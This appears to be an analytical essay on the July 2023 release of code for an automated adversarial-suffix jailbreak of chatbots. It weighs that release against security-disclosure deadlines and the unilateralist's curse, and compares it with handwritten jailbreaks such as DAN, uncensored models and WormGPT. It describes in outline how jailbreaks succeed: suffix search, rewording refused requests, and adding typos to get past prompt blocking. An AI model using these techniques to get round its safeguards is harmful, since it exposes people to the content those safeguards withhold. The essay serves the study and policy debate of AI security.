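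Defenders of the release answer that nobody can check a claim without the means to repeat it. In the first week, according to a Register report passed on by one of Schneier's readers, a Google researcher acknowledged the paper's claim but said that Bard did not reproduce its examples. Kolter replied that "there is some randomness involved". The team had allowed itself eight tries per request on Google's model, so one failed attempt proves little. With the code, a sceptic can make new suffixes and measure how often they work.

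Printed suffixes are a poor substitute for the code. A suffix built on one model may work poorly on another. A laboratory that tests its new chatbot with only the suffixes from the paper could easily conclude that the chatbot is safe, even though a new search would find one that breaks it.

Critics can point out that defenders of the release contradict themselves if they say both that the code adds nothing for attackers, because the paper is enough, and that researchers need the code to check the result.

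Attackers and researchers still differ in motive. A person who badly wants to misuse a model may spend two weeks rebuilding an attack. A researcher with other projects probably will not spend that long confirming somebody else's result, but might spend an afternoon on it. Releasing the code would therefore help defenders more than it helps dedicated attackers. However, it removes the main obstacle for hobbyists who can run the code but could not write it, so the critic's argument still applies to them.

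Zou and colleagues could have compromised by publishing the paper and sending the program only to laboratories and companies that asked for it. The Grover team had done something similar, publishing its code and dataset at once but for some months giving the larger model weights only to researchers who requested them. In 2019 two master's students at Brown University rebuilt a version of GPT-2 to show that holding back part of a release is futile, and a short search program is far cheaper to rebuild than a language model. Restricting the code would therefore probably have delayed wider access by only a few weeks. Whether that delay would have been worthwhile depends on what the companies would have done with the time.

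### When the least cautious group decides

When the team released the code in July 2023, it made the decision for everybody, including groups that might have found the same attack and kept quiet. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why such decisions tend to go wrong even when everyone means well. If several people can each take a step that affects all the others, whoever rates it most highly will take it, and is also the most likely to have overrated it.

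Suppose that $N$ groups could each release something whose true value to the world is $V^*$. Each group estimates that value with a random error, and $F$ is the cumulative distribution of the errors. If the release is in truth harmful, so that $V^*$ is negative, the chance that a given group mistakenly thinks it good is $p = 1 - F(-V^*)$. The chance that at least one group makes the mistake is

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^N = 1 - F(-V^*)^N.$$

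If a release has a true value of −1 and each group's estimate of it has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, a single group would wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one group does so is 29% with two groups, about 50% with four and 82% with ten, even though none of them is reckless or biased.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position hold back enough to remove the bias. They can do this without talking to one another. In one version of the model, where the true values of such projects also vary around zero, each of two groups should act only if its own estimate exceeds 0.54. With four groups, the threshold is 1. The groups can instead vote or defer to an institution. After two studies that some people thought could help bioweapons makers, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen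 papers for dangerous content and take outside advice. Zou and colleagues put their paper and code online themselves, so no editor had to approve them.

The model may not describe July 2023 well. It assumes independent judgements, but Carlini and Nasr had read drafts. There is also no sign that another group had a working suffix program and had decided to withhold it. However, Zou and colleagues describe informing the companies but never mention consulting them. The model also assumes that everyone acts purely for the common good. Bostrom and colleagues note that scientists win honours for being first, and suspect that science now has little or no bias against acting unilaterally. If so, the tendency to publish is stronger than the formula suggests.

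The best-known objection to the principle of conformity appears in the paper that proposed it, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. The paper concedes that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries opposed. It discusses Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, builds on this concession. It argues that people already have plenty of reasons to conform, from loyalty to fear of punishment, and that another rule favouring conformity would slow progress generally. The essay accepts caution about weapons technology, where people widely understand the harm, but argues that in other fields advocates of inaction should point to specific harms.

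That is a fair demand to make of critics of the 2023 release, and they cannot meet it with the unilateralist's curse alone, because its formula gives the chance of a mistake only if one assumes the release was harmful. One reader of the essay replied that independent action is good until a technology is powerful enough, and then it suddenly isn't. Another suggested "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally". Under that rule, the team could have formed its own view of the code and then asked a few outsiders before releasing it.

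Bostrom and colleagues add that the problem is worse when a step is irreversible. A group that withholds code in July can still release it in September, but it cannot undo a release. This is a better argument for delaying the code than for keeping it secret permanently. The paper could still have appeared on 27 July, so the team could have delayed the code and kept its claim to be first.

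## How the security field decides when to publish an exploit

Researchers who find flaws in software have long had the option of telling the vendor first and releasing the details on a set date. They still disagree about how long to wait and how much to release, and the best-known organisations have changed their rules several times since 2000.

### Why researchers began to publish flaws

A person who finds a flaw in somebody else's program can report it privately, but the vendor may do nothing, since a repair costs money and customers who do not know about the flaw cannot demand one. The finder can instead publish all the details without waiting for the vendor, which is called full disclosure. Google (2010) gave two reasons for doing this on its security blog. Criminals may already be using the flaw, so users need to hear about it immediately to protect themselves, and publicity makes the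 vendor hurry. The opposing argument is that users are safer if the vendor can prepare a patch before attackers learn the details. In 2010 people mostly called that practice responsible disclosure, and many now call it coordinated disclosure. Google saw no particular consensus on which practice made users safer.

Both arguments depend on whether attackers have already found the flaw, which the people deciding usually cannot check. Keeping quiet mostly protects the vendor from embarrassment if attackers already know about the flaw, but publication gives them something new if they don't.

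Most of the field adopted a compromise, which is to give vendors a deadline before publishing a flaw. One of the earliest deadlines came from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group that collects reports of flaws and passes them to vendors. It was funded by the US Defense Department and is based at Carnegie Mellon, the university that announced the suffix attack in 2023. Until 2000 it published only flaws that vendors had fixed, while some well-known bug hunters gave companies just a few hours' warning, according to Information Security News. On 3 October 2000 CERT/CC (2000) told readers of Bugtraq, a mailing list about software flaws, that it would start publishing every flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. *CERT will publicize all new security vulnerabilities within 45 days* (Menke, 2000) reported that the first ones were due around 20 November.

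CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still has the 45-day limit, which CERT/CC explains in a set of questions and answers. It defends publishing flaws that have no fix on the grounds that people already do so all the time, often with working exploits. Without a responsible channel, it says, finders "often feel they have no choice" but to go public to pressure the vendor to act. It does not publish sooner because large organisations already find 45 days hard to meet, and announcing a flaw that nobody is exploiting may not serve public safety.

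CERT/CC publishes before its usual deadline if attackers are already using the flaw, and after it if the repair requires what it calls "hard changes", such as a new technical standard or a rewrite of an operating system's core. Before publication, it shares the information with trusted people who can help, including outside experts, operators of critical infrastructure, and sometimes vendors whose products are not affected.

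### Project Zero and the ninety-day deadline

Project Zero is a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used products, including those of Google's competitors. It made 90 days the standard wait between reporting a flaw to the vendor and publishing it. Companies that missed the deadline disliked it. In February 2015, after exposing unfixed flaws in Apple and Microsoft products, Project Zero added a 14-day grace period for vendors that had already scheduled a patch, according to MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015).

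In 2020 Google's Project Zero tried publishing a flaw's technical details on day 90 even if the vendor had fixed it on day 20. A vendor that wanted its customers to have more time to install the patch therefore had a reason to finish early. Willis (2021), writing for Project Zero, reported no significant change in how fast patches arrived. Vendors also kept complaining that technical details came out before most users had updated. So in 2021 the team moved to a rule it called "90+30". Vendors still had 90 days, but if they met the deadline, Project Zero held back the details for another 30 days after the patch. In an example from Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, a vendor finishes on day 47 and the details come out on day 77.

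The 2020 trial is evidence that changing the reward for early fixes has little effect within a year. It doesn't show whether the deadline itself speeds repairs, since vendors had 90 days both before and during the trial.

Willis called the extra 30 days "a slight regression" for the rapid release of technical details. He said that while defenders waited for those details, they would find it harder to judge how urgent a patch is, test whether it works, look for similar bugs and write rules that detect an attack. Fredrikson made the same case for publishing attacks on machine learning, but Willis made it while agreeing to a delay.

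He also believed that Project Zero's publications helped defenders more than attackers. He based this on what the team had seen first-hand, and gave no counts of attacks before and after publication. He acknowledged that opportunistic attacks may follow a quick release, and fairly remarked that they are much more visible than the benefits. A burst of attacks in the week after somebody publishes an exploit makes the news, but nobody hears about a break-in that failed because an administrator had read the write-up. Because the benefits are so hard to see, his own conclusion is also hard to check.

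The Zero Day Initiative, a programme run by the security company Trend Micro, buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors. It ordinarily gives vendors 120 days to issue an update or a suitable mitigation before it discloses a flaw. In 2022 it set shorter limits for flaws that survive a failed patch, because vendors kept shipping patches that did not work and it was paying for the same bug more than once. TechTarget's *Zero Day Initiative launches new bug disclosure timelines* (2022) lists the new limits: 30 days for critical flaws that attackers are likely to exploit, 60 where the old patch gives some protection, and 90 for less serious flaws.

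### Shorter deadlines in 2026

Language models can now find flaws and write exploits, and the organisations that set disclosure deadlines have reacted in opposite ways. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) covers flaws that the company and its models find in other people's software. OpenAI sets no fixed deadline for disclosure by default, because it expects its models to find more bugs, and more complicated ones, that will take maintainers longer to fix. It reserves the right to publish if it sees a public interest in doing so.

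A year later the pressure was mostly towards shorter waits. Himanshu Anand, a firewall analyst at the internet company Cloudflare, argued in 2026 that the 90-day model was out of date. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* summarises his examples. Anand had reported a flaw that let shoppers check out of an online store without paying, and learned that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. He then used a language model to build a working exploit from the published patches for React, a common web framework. This took half an hour, where experienced engineers used to need days. In his last example, Hyunwoo Kim had found a Linux flaw and agreed with the makers of Linux distributions to keep it secret for five days. Within hours, before any distribution had a patch, other people had found and published the same kind of flaw.

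These are anecdotes that Anand chose to make a point. The eleven reports show that honest researchers were finding the same bug, but he can't tell from them how many criminals may have found it and kept quiet. Still, organisations with far more cases than Anand reached the same view.

Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced on 13 November that Project Zero was ending its 90+30 policy, which held back details for an extra 30 days after a fix. It now publishes 90 days after reporting a flaw, whether or not the vendor has fixed it. The wait falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. Project Zero dropped the extra 30 days because attackers can work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so holding back the details after a fix gives users a false sense of secrecy. It also no longer has time to argue with vendors about what counts as fixed, now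 that it finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year.

The vendors Project Zero consulted sensibly objected that a sudden cut to the disclosure deadline would expose users to unfixed flaws. They also warned that vendors might fix bugs reported by Project Zero ahead of worse ones from other sources, or decide they could not meet the deadline and stop trying. Project Zero responded by phasing the cuts in. Ivan Milenkovic of the security company Qualys thought the objections fair, but said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028* that "the alternative was letting attackers set the deadline".

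Three days after Silvanovich's post, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the company's own wait before disclosure from 90 days to 30 for high-severity and critical flaws and to 45 for the rest. The change applies to reports made from 1 January 2027. The company says other people are finding the same bugs more often, so a flaw can no longer be expected to stay private for months.

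| Organisation | When the rule applies | Wait before the details come out |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | Since October 2000 | 45 days, fixed or not |
| Project Zero | 2020 trial | 90 days, fixed or not |
| Project Zero | 2021 to November 2026 | 90 days if unfixed, otherwise 30 days after the fix |
| Zero Day Initiative | Since August 2022 | 120 days, or 30 to 90 after a failed patch |
| OpenAI | Since June 2025 | No fixed limit |
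| Project Zero | Since 13 November 2026 | 90 days, falling to 60 in 2027 and 30 in 2028, fixed or not |
| Anthropic | From January 2027 | 30 days for serious flaws, 45 for others |

Project Zero and Anthropic disagree about whether a flaw's severity should affect the disclosure deadline. Silvanovich argues that it should not, because severity has no effect on how likely attackers are to find the flaw. But the expected damage depends on both severity and the likelihood of discovery. Project Zero can ignore severity because it reports only flaws of substantial severity anyway.

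OpenAI's worry about the people who have to make the repairs also persists. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, warned in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* that "eventually, the software maintainers are just going to burn out and give up". The same article cites the firm VulnCheck, which counted 100,000 new vulnerabilities in 2026, more than double the 2025 total. On 2 November, Anthropic (2026) listed 5,087 flaws it had reported to open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, about one in eight. Some of those reports may have been only days old, so the low figure doesn't prove that maintainers are failing, but it gives reason to doubt that a 30-day deadline will produce a fix within 30 days.

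### Advisories, proofs of concept and finished tools

The security field cares about what researchers publish as much as when they publish it. An advisory is a warning that a product has a flaw, with instructions for users. A proof of concept is code that shows the flaw is real. A packaged tool lets people exploit the flaw even if they don't understand it. In 2000, CERT/CC adopted its 45-day rule, agreeing to publish flaws even when no patch existed. It said it would continue to refuse to publish exploits, according to Government Technology.

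Project Zero publishes technical details, but in July 2025 it began a trial that separated them more sharply from the announcement of a flaw (Willis, 2025). About a week after reporting a flaw, it would name the vendor, the product, and the dates of the report and the deadline. Until the deadline, it would release no proof of concept, and nothing it thought would help someone find the flaw. Willis called this "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". The announcements were meant for companies further down the supply chain, such as a phone maker that depends on a chip company's driver and cannot ship the repair until it knows there is one to ask for.

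AI makes these categories harder to distinguish. If a language model can turn a patch into an exploit in half an hour, then the patch is close to being a proof of concept, and an advisory now only slows down people without access to a good model. In another of Anand's cases, the Copy Fail flaw, a 732-byte script could give an attacker full control of nearly every Linux distribution released since 2017. A script that small would not normally be called a packaged tool, but a beginner could use it as one. Within days of publication, Iranian attackers were using the flaw to hijack servers.

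### GitHub and the Exchange exploit

The hardest disputes arise when a proof of concept appears in the middle of an attack. In early March 2021 Microsoft issued emergency patches for four flaws, later called ProxyLogon, in its mail server software, Exchange. Hafnium, a Chinese state-backed group, had been exploiting them since January. At least ten such groups had joined in by the time of the dispute, and Packet Storm's *Critics Fume After Github Removes Exploit Code For Exchange Vulnerabilities* reported as many as 100,000 infected servers.

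About a week after the patches, security researcher Nguyen Jang posted a proof of concept on GitHub with an explanation in Vietnamese. The 169-line Python file exploited one of the flaws, which let an attacker skip the login and act as an administrator. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, soon took the file down. GitHub emailed Jang that his code broke its Acceptable Use Policies (Malwarebytes, 2021).

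Jang's code did not work as published. "It will be crashed with many of errors," he said, adding that he had done it "just for trolling the reader". But according to Malwarebytes, a slight modification was enough to make it install web shells, small programs that let an intruder control a server from outside. When code is broken on purpose, someone who understands the flaw can repair it quickly and learn from it, while someone who only wants to run it is stuck. Jang's code had much the same effect, though he may have meant it as a joke.

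Researchers protested at once when GitHub, which Microsoft owns, removed a proof-of-concept exploit. GitHub said it acted to protect servers under heavy attack. Critics suspected it was policing legitimate research because the flaw was in a Microsoft product. The removal achieved little, since the same code stayed up on GitLab, a competitor, as Vumetric's *Microsoft's GitHub under fire after disappearing proof-of-concept exploit* (2021) noted.

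Tenable, which sells security products, makes the critics' case in *GitHub's Role in, and Responsibility to, the Security Community*. It argues that GitHub kept defenders from studying the code while attackers were breaking into servers everywhere, and that it was foolish to think removing the code had put it out of anyone's reach. The second complaint weakens the first, because if attackers could get the code elsewhere, so could defenders, and GitHub had mostly inconvenienced both. The better objection is that a company with a stake in the flaw removed research about it, under rules that did not clearly cover the case.

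In April, GitHub asked security researchers for comments on its rules for malware and exploits. Under the policies that followed, GitHub may remove proof-of-concept exploits that are being used in attacks, according to G5 Cyber Security's *GitHub's new policies allow removal of PoC exploits used in attacks*. Removal therefore depends on how people are using the code, which the person publishing it cannot know in advance.

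The case is poor evidence on whether publishing exploits increases attacks, although people on both sides have used it that way. Jang's code cannot have started the mass break-ins, because they began before it was published. Since copies of the code remained online, nobody can tell how many of the later attacks would have happened without it.

### The July 2023 release under these rules

The suffix code also appeared on GitHub, two years after the Exchange dispute. As far as anyone knew, nobody was using it in attacks at the time, so GitHub had no reason under its rule to remove it. The customs about notice and deadlines are stricter.

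| Custom | What happened in July 2023 |
|---|---|
| Tell the vendor before the public | Followed, at least for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic |
| Wait at least 30 days, usually longer | Departed from: the companies had the full method for three or four days at most, by Metz's account |
| Allow extra time for repairs that go deep | No extra time |
| Publish on the date even if there is no fix | Followed |
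| Announce the flaw first and release the details later | Departed from: finding, method and code came out together |
| Keep working exploits back | Partly followed: a few strings printed, the rest withheld |

If the companies received the method on Monday 24 July, the earliest day that fits Metz's report, CERT/CC's 45 days would have ended on 7 September and Project Zero's 90 days on 22 October. Even under Anthropic's new limit of 30 days for serious flaws, the code would have stayed private until 23 August. The notice would look roughly normal only if the companies received the undated preliminary results in May with enough detail to work from, and nothing in their statements suggests that.

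A defender of the release could point to exceptions in the same rules. Project Zero and Anthropic both cut the wait to seven days when attackers are already exploiting a flaw, and Project Zero may publish at any time if others have made the details public. The defender could argue that these exceptions applied because people had been jailbreaking ChatGPT by hand for months. Project Zero's 2023 rules also covered variants. When it found a close relative of a bug it had already reported, it added the details to the old report and gave the vendor no new deadline. The defender could then argue that automatic suffixes were a variant of a flaw the companies already knew about, so the companies had no right to another 90 days.

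This stretches the exceptions a long way. Project Zero applied its variant rule to relatives of one bug that it had reported itself. Programmers have known about memory errors for decades, but nobody treats a new one in a web browser as public for that reason. OpenAI could learn from the handwritten jailbreaks that its refusal training could fail, but not that a program could produce new failures without limit. Even a seven-day deadline is longer than three or four days.

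The argument from rediscovery, which drove the embargo cuts of 2026, also provides only limited support for the team's case. A long embargo makes little sense if somebody else will find the flaw next week, but in 2023 people looked for such attacks without the help of today's models. If another capable team would have needed months, as the failure of Carlini's group suggests, a 45-day wait would have carried a fairly small risk that an attacker would find the method first. Waiting was more likely to hurt the team itself, since another laboratory might have published before it did.

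Some of these customs don't suit chatbots well. Project Zero used to allow 30 days after a patch for users to install it. Those 30 days would have been pointless for ChatGPT, whose users install nothing, and for downloaded models, many copies of which would never be updated.

The search program is also an unusual exploit because it resembles a testing tool. One of Schneier's readers thought the strings looked like the product of fuzzing, a standard test in which a program feeds software strange input until something breaks. Security researchers publish fuzzers freely, and a company could use the Carnegie Mellon code in a similar way to test its own model. But a fuzzer usually produces a crash, which takes real skill to turn into an attack, whereas the suffix program produces a string that anyone can paste into a chatbot.

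Under the rule that CERT/CC kept in 2000, the team would presumably have held back the program as well as the strings.

Zou and colleagues could also have reported the attack to CERT/CC, which is based at Carnegie Mellon and passes reports to many vendors at once, including some whose products may turn out not to be affected. They name four companies that they told, and the list doesn't include smaller firms with their own chatbots or businesses that had built products on ChatGPT. CERT/CC can decline reports, and might well have declined one about a chatbot in 2023, but it would have known how to reach more than four companies in a week.

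### A deadline without a patch

The most serious objection to judging the release this way is that disclosure deadlines were designed for bugs that someone can fix, and nobody knew of a general fix for the suffix attack. If no fix will exist after 45 days, or long afterward, delaying publication only keeps users unaware of a risk they take every day.

Disclosure deadlines exist largely because patches are not always ready. CERT/CC adopted its 45-day deadline so that flaws would become public even without a patch, and Project Zero's newest rule applies whether or not a patch exists. Both give the vendor a known date and some time to prepare for it.

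Vendors can prepare for an exploit's publication without fixing the flaw. The Zero Day Initiative accepts a mitigation, and Silvanovich urges vendors to plan for measures other than patches, such as temporarily switching off the part of a program that contains the flaw. Given 45 days with the attack program before the public had it, a chatbot company could have tested a filter for unreadable input, limited what its model may do when it reads web pages, or warned its business customers not to connect the model to anything valuable. After 27 July, it had to do the same work while anyone with the right computer could be making new attack strings.

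Nobody in July 2023 could have named a date for fixing refusal training, so CERT/CC's allowance for hard changes seems a weak argument for an even longer wait. Project Zero made similar exceptions for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in the design of computer processors, and Anthropic negotiates a timetable when the repair means changing a technical standard. In those cases engineers could see roughly what the repair would involve and how long it might take. Under its old rules, Project Zero refused even the 14-day grace period to a vendor that did not expect to finish within 104 days. An extension until refusal training was fixed would have been open-ended, and the flaw would have stayed secret while companies connected chatbots to email and web browsers, the outcome the authors most wanted to avoid.

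The security field's customs support a short, fixed wait better than a long one. They also suggest a way to warn people during the wait, which is to announce the problem at the start and withhold the method until the deadline, as Project Zero has done since 2025. This would have been harder with the suffix attack than with a faulty chip driver. Willis promises that Project Zero's announcements will leave out anything that would help someone find the flaw, but the news that suffixes transfer from downloadable models would itself have helped someone find the attack. The team could have announced only that it had an automatic attack on several leading chatbots, with the success rates and a date for publishing the rest, but sceptics could not have checked the claim until September.

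## What the release gave misusers that they did not already have

Zou and colleagues defended the release partly by saying that it added little harm, since handwritten jailbreaks were already widespread. Estimating this marginal harm requires comparing what a person could get before 27 July 2023, from chatbots or anywhere else, with what the same person could get using the suffixes or the program. Their paper measures only what the suffixes could do. Most of the evidence about the alternatives comes from other researchers, some of it published later.

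### What misusers had in July 2023

Anyone who wanted a chatbot to break its rules in the summer of 2023 could copy a prompt from a website. Rachel Metz's Bloomberg article *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts* (2023) profiled Alex Albert, a 22-year-old computer science student who had started the site Jailbreak Chat early that year. Albert collected prompts from Reddit and other forums. Visitors could add their own and vote on how well each one worked, which showed newcomers which to try first. One prompt got ChatGPT to explain how to pick a lock by having it play an evil confidant. That prompt worked only occasionally on GPT-4, but Albert described another that could get GPT-4 to give detailed instructions for making a Molotov cocktail.

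Many jailbreak prompts were already public. By March 2023, discussion of jailbreaks on Reddit's ChatGPT and OpenAI forums centered on a prompt called DAN, for "do anything now", according to *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (2023), which draws on about 66,000 posts. DAN tells the chatbot to play a character who has no rules. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023 and grouped them by similarity. Ten of the eleven largest groups were in circulation by the end of May 2023, two months before the suffix code was released.

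A misuser could also download a model that did not refuse. Databricks, a software company, had released a small open-weight model called Dolly in April 2023 without training it on human ratings. Shen and colleagues asked it questions that OpenAI's usage policy forbids, without using a jailbreak, and it answered 85.7% of them. Other people took chatbots that refused and trained them further on conversations with the refusals removed. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, found eight scripts that remove refusals from training data by searching for stock phrases such as "As an AI language model, I cannot".

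Lin and colleagues counted 42 new uncensored models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in April 2023 and 872 in March 2025. Uncensored models include those never trained to refuse requests. One of these, GPT-J, had been on the site since March 2022 and reportedly powered WormGPT, a chatbot that its sellers marketed on underground forums.

These models were far smaller than GPT-4, so their answers were probably worse. They also didn't always comply. When Lin and colleagues tested a sample of 84, the models answered about 69% of harmful requests without a stock refusal phrase, compared with 23% for the ordinary models they tested.

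Web search was the simplest alternative to the suffix code. It is free, and a reader can often check one page against another, which is difficult with a chatbot's answer. But a search engine finds only existing text. It can't write a phishing email to a particular accountant or adapt a piece of malware, so for custom text it is fairer to compare the code with handwritten jailbreaks and uncensored models.

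### The comparison missing from the paper

On the closed chatbots, Zou and colleagues compared their suffixes only with the bare request and with the request plus an instruction to begin with "Sure, here's". On GPT-3.5, the suffixes raised the success rate across 388 requests from 1.8% for the bare request to as much as 86.6%.

The suffixes clearly beat the "Sure, here's" instruction. That instruction is handwritten, so in a narrow sense it is a manual baseline, but a very weak one. The researchers did not test DAN or any other prompt from Jailbreak Chat, so the 86.6% is consistent with the release adding a large marginal harm or almost none.

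Suppose that handwritten prompts break a share $m$ of the requests and suffixes break a share $s$. The share $a$ that only the suffixes break must then satisfy

$$\max(0,\; s - m) \;\le\; a \;\le\; \min(s,\; 1 - m).$$

Zou and colleagues report how often the suffixes worked but not how often handwritten prompts did. On GPT-3.5, the suffixes worked 86.6% of the time. If handwritten prompts never worked, the suffixes added all 86.6 points. If handwritten prompts worked 70% of the time, the suffixes added between 16.6 and 30 points, depending on how often both worked on the same request. If handwritten prompts worked 99% of the time, the suffixes added at most one point.

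Shen and colleagues come closest to supplying a value for $m$. They tested 55 handwritten prompts, five from each of the eleven largest families, on the same versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that the Carnegie Mellon team had attacked. On average, the prompts succeeded 68.5% of the time on both models. The best one succeeded 99.8% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 99.9% on GPT-4.

These numbers are not directly comparable with the suffix results because the questions were easier. They covered everything OpenAI's policy restricted, including legal advice and campaign emails for lobbyists, and the two models answered more than 40% of them without a jailbreak. The illegal-activity questions allow a closer comparison because both models usually refused them.

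| Model | Request alone, Zou | With "Sure, here's", Zou | Any of several suffixes, Zou | Request alone, Shen | Average handwritten prompt, Shen | Best handwritten prompt, Shen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8 | 5.7 | 86.6 | 5.3 | 51.7 | 100 |
| GPT-4 | 8.0 | 13.1 | 46.9 | 1.3 | 54.4 | 100 |
| Claude 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.1 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

The figures are percentages, and the last three columns cover only illegal-activity questions. Shen and colleagues also used a stricter standard than Zou and colleagues, who accepted any reasonable attempt to comply. Shen and colleagues counted an answer as a failure if it described a botnet without explaining how to build one.

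The best prompt's success rate overstates what a misuser could expect, because the researchers identified that prompt only after seeing the results. But 15 of the 55 prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-3.5, so a person choosing at random would need about four tries to find one. Some of the 55 appeared after the code's release in July 2023, but at least one highly effective prompt was older. Five prompts exceeded 95% on both models, and the oldest of these had been online for over 240 days when the collection ended in December, so it was posted by early May.

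Handwritten prompts did much worse in other tests. *MasterKey* (2023), published the same month as the suffix code, reports average success rates for existing prompts of 21.12% on GPT-3.5, 0.4% on Google's Bard and 0.63% on Microsoft's Bing Chat. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023) reports that success fell substantially between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but stayed high. The gap between 21% and 68.5% on GPT-3.5 probably comes from the choice of prompts and questions. An average also understates what a misuser could do, since a misuser can switch to another prompt when one fails.

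The Google figures give more reason to think the release helped misusers. If handwritten prompts almost never worked on Bard, a suffix that worked would have been a real gain, and the team's suffixes succeeded on 66% of requests to PaLM 2, the Google model it tested. However, Shen and colleagues found a handwritten prompt that worked 91% of the time on a version of PaLM 2, so Bard may simply have had protection that the model itself lacked. Claude 1 may also have been a gain, since suffixes raised the success rate from zero to 47.9% and Shen and colleagues did not test it. The claim that the release added little harm is therefore much better supported for OpenAI's chatbots than for Google's or Anthropic's.

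The suffix program's main advantage was a supply of fresh attacks, which would matter more once companies began blocking the famous prompts. But a misuser could get something similar by misspelling an old prompt. On the GPT-3.5 version of November 2023, the average success rate of the 55 prompts fell to 10.3%, and the best prompt succeeded 47.7% of the time. The model even refused to add one and one when the sum came with a blocked prompt, which suggests that OpenAI was detecting the prompts themselves. When Shen and colleagues put typing errors into a tenth of the words, the best prompt's success rate rose to 85.7%.

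Shen and colleagues knew of the suffix attack but thought handwritten prompts were potentially more harmful, because anyone can find them and use them without further work. Comparing the attack with handwritten prompts in July 2023 would have strengthened the suffix paper's ethics statement, but it would also have made the attack look less impressive, at least on ChatGPT.

*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) makes the same defence more carefully. The paper accompanies a release of models whose refusals its researchers had removed. In its ethics statement, the researchers note that similar versions of nine of the original models were already public. They had evaluated public versions of five and found, but did not test, versions of the other four. They claim only that comparable models are available, "not that they are equally effective". Zou and colleagues could have claimed only that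 handwritten jailbreaks were already available, but they went further and called the added harm small.

### Thirty seconds of rewording

A researcher spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, and nearly all of them then succeeded. Changing "Generate instructions" to "Create a tutorial" was often enough. If these were the requests that had failed with every suffix, there were about 52 of them, and the rewording took at most 26 minutes in total.

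The 86.6% success rate on GPT-3.5 understates what a person with a suffix could do, because rewording a refused request sometimes worked. The model could refuse to give instructions for a crime but write a tutorial on it, which is no safer, so some of its refusals depended more on the wording of a request than on its content.

But the test shows little about what the suffix contributed, because Zou and colleagues describe no run in which someone reworded the requests without a suffix. Rewording alone might have worked on many of the requests, so that a patient user needed no suffix, or it might have failed on nearly all of them, so that most of the successes depended on the suffix. The person doing the rewording was also an expert who had helped design the attack, and the paper gives no exact count of successes. The team did not repeat the exercise on the other commercial models, though it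 mentions scattered successes with them.

The result also weakens the paper's claim that handwritten jailbreaks take substantial effort. Half a minute per request is not much effort, and a novice who needed ten times as long would still spend only five minutes.

### What the attack costs to run

*Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) reports that finding a suffix took about 12 hours on average on one A100, a graphics card built for data centres. That comes to about $24 at an assumed rental price of two dollars an hour. Some of the models attacked had extra training to resist such suffixes, so an undefended chatbot such as Vicuna should take less time. A suffix meant to transfer to other models should take more, because the program has to test each candidate on several models and many requests.

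Money was therefore a small obstacle compared with skill. The user had to rent or own the graphics card, install research software, download the open models and work out what had gone wrong when the program crashed, but did not need to understand the mathematics. The resulting string worked on Vicuna but might not work on ChatGPT, so the user had to try it there and perhaps start again. Kolter told the audience at a live demonstration in December 2023 that even the string he had chosen for it worked on GPT-3.5 only about half the time and was harder to get working on GPT-4.

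| What the misuser does | Equipment | Skill | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches the web | Any computer | None | Finds only existing material |
| Pastes a handwritten jailbreak | Any computer | None | Companies block the best-known ones |
| Pastes a printed suffix | Any computer | None | Few strings, and easy to block |
| Runs an uncensored model | A good home computer | Installing software | Weaker than the leading chatbots |
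| Runs the suffix search | A data-centre graphics card for some hours | Using research code | The result may not transfer |

Copying a printed suffix takes neither the graphics card nor the skill needed to run the code. Someone who read the Times or Schneier's blog could paste the string into ChatGPT within a minute. But that person could equally paste a prompt from Jailbreak Chat, so the printed strings added only a handful of jailbreaks to the hundreds already available. They were also harder to fix once OpenAI blocked them. Users can read a blocked role-play prompt, guess why it was blocked and change some words. A suffix is gibberish, so a user who doesn't have the program can do little except try another.

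The one advantage of the printed strings was that they were well known. Kolter guessed that the companies blocked the newspaper's string because so many users sent it. He was outside the companies, but his guess is the closest thing to evidence that the public used the attack. Most of those users were probably curious readers testing whether it worked, as Willison had done on the first day.

Misusers able to run the released code could generate suffixes that no filter had seen and target a new open model as soon as one appeared. But the evidence about GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 suggests that handwritten prompts already worked for all but a few of the people misusing OpenAI's models. They may have failed for more of the people misusing Bard.

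### What misusers did afterwards

Studies of the criminal market show that misusers choose models that don't refuse. Lin and colleagues searched directories of AI tools and identified 52 web applications running on uncensored models, for purposes that included erotic role-play, hacking and malicious code. On three underground forums, they found 32 listings related to such models. Experienced users there taught newcomers to build cheap alternatives to WormGPT, with scripts and detailed instructions. Following these lessons takes about as much skill as using the suffix code, but the result is a chatbot that no company can patch.

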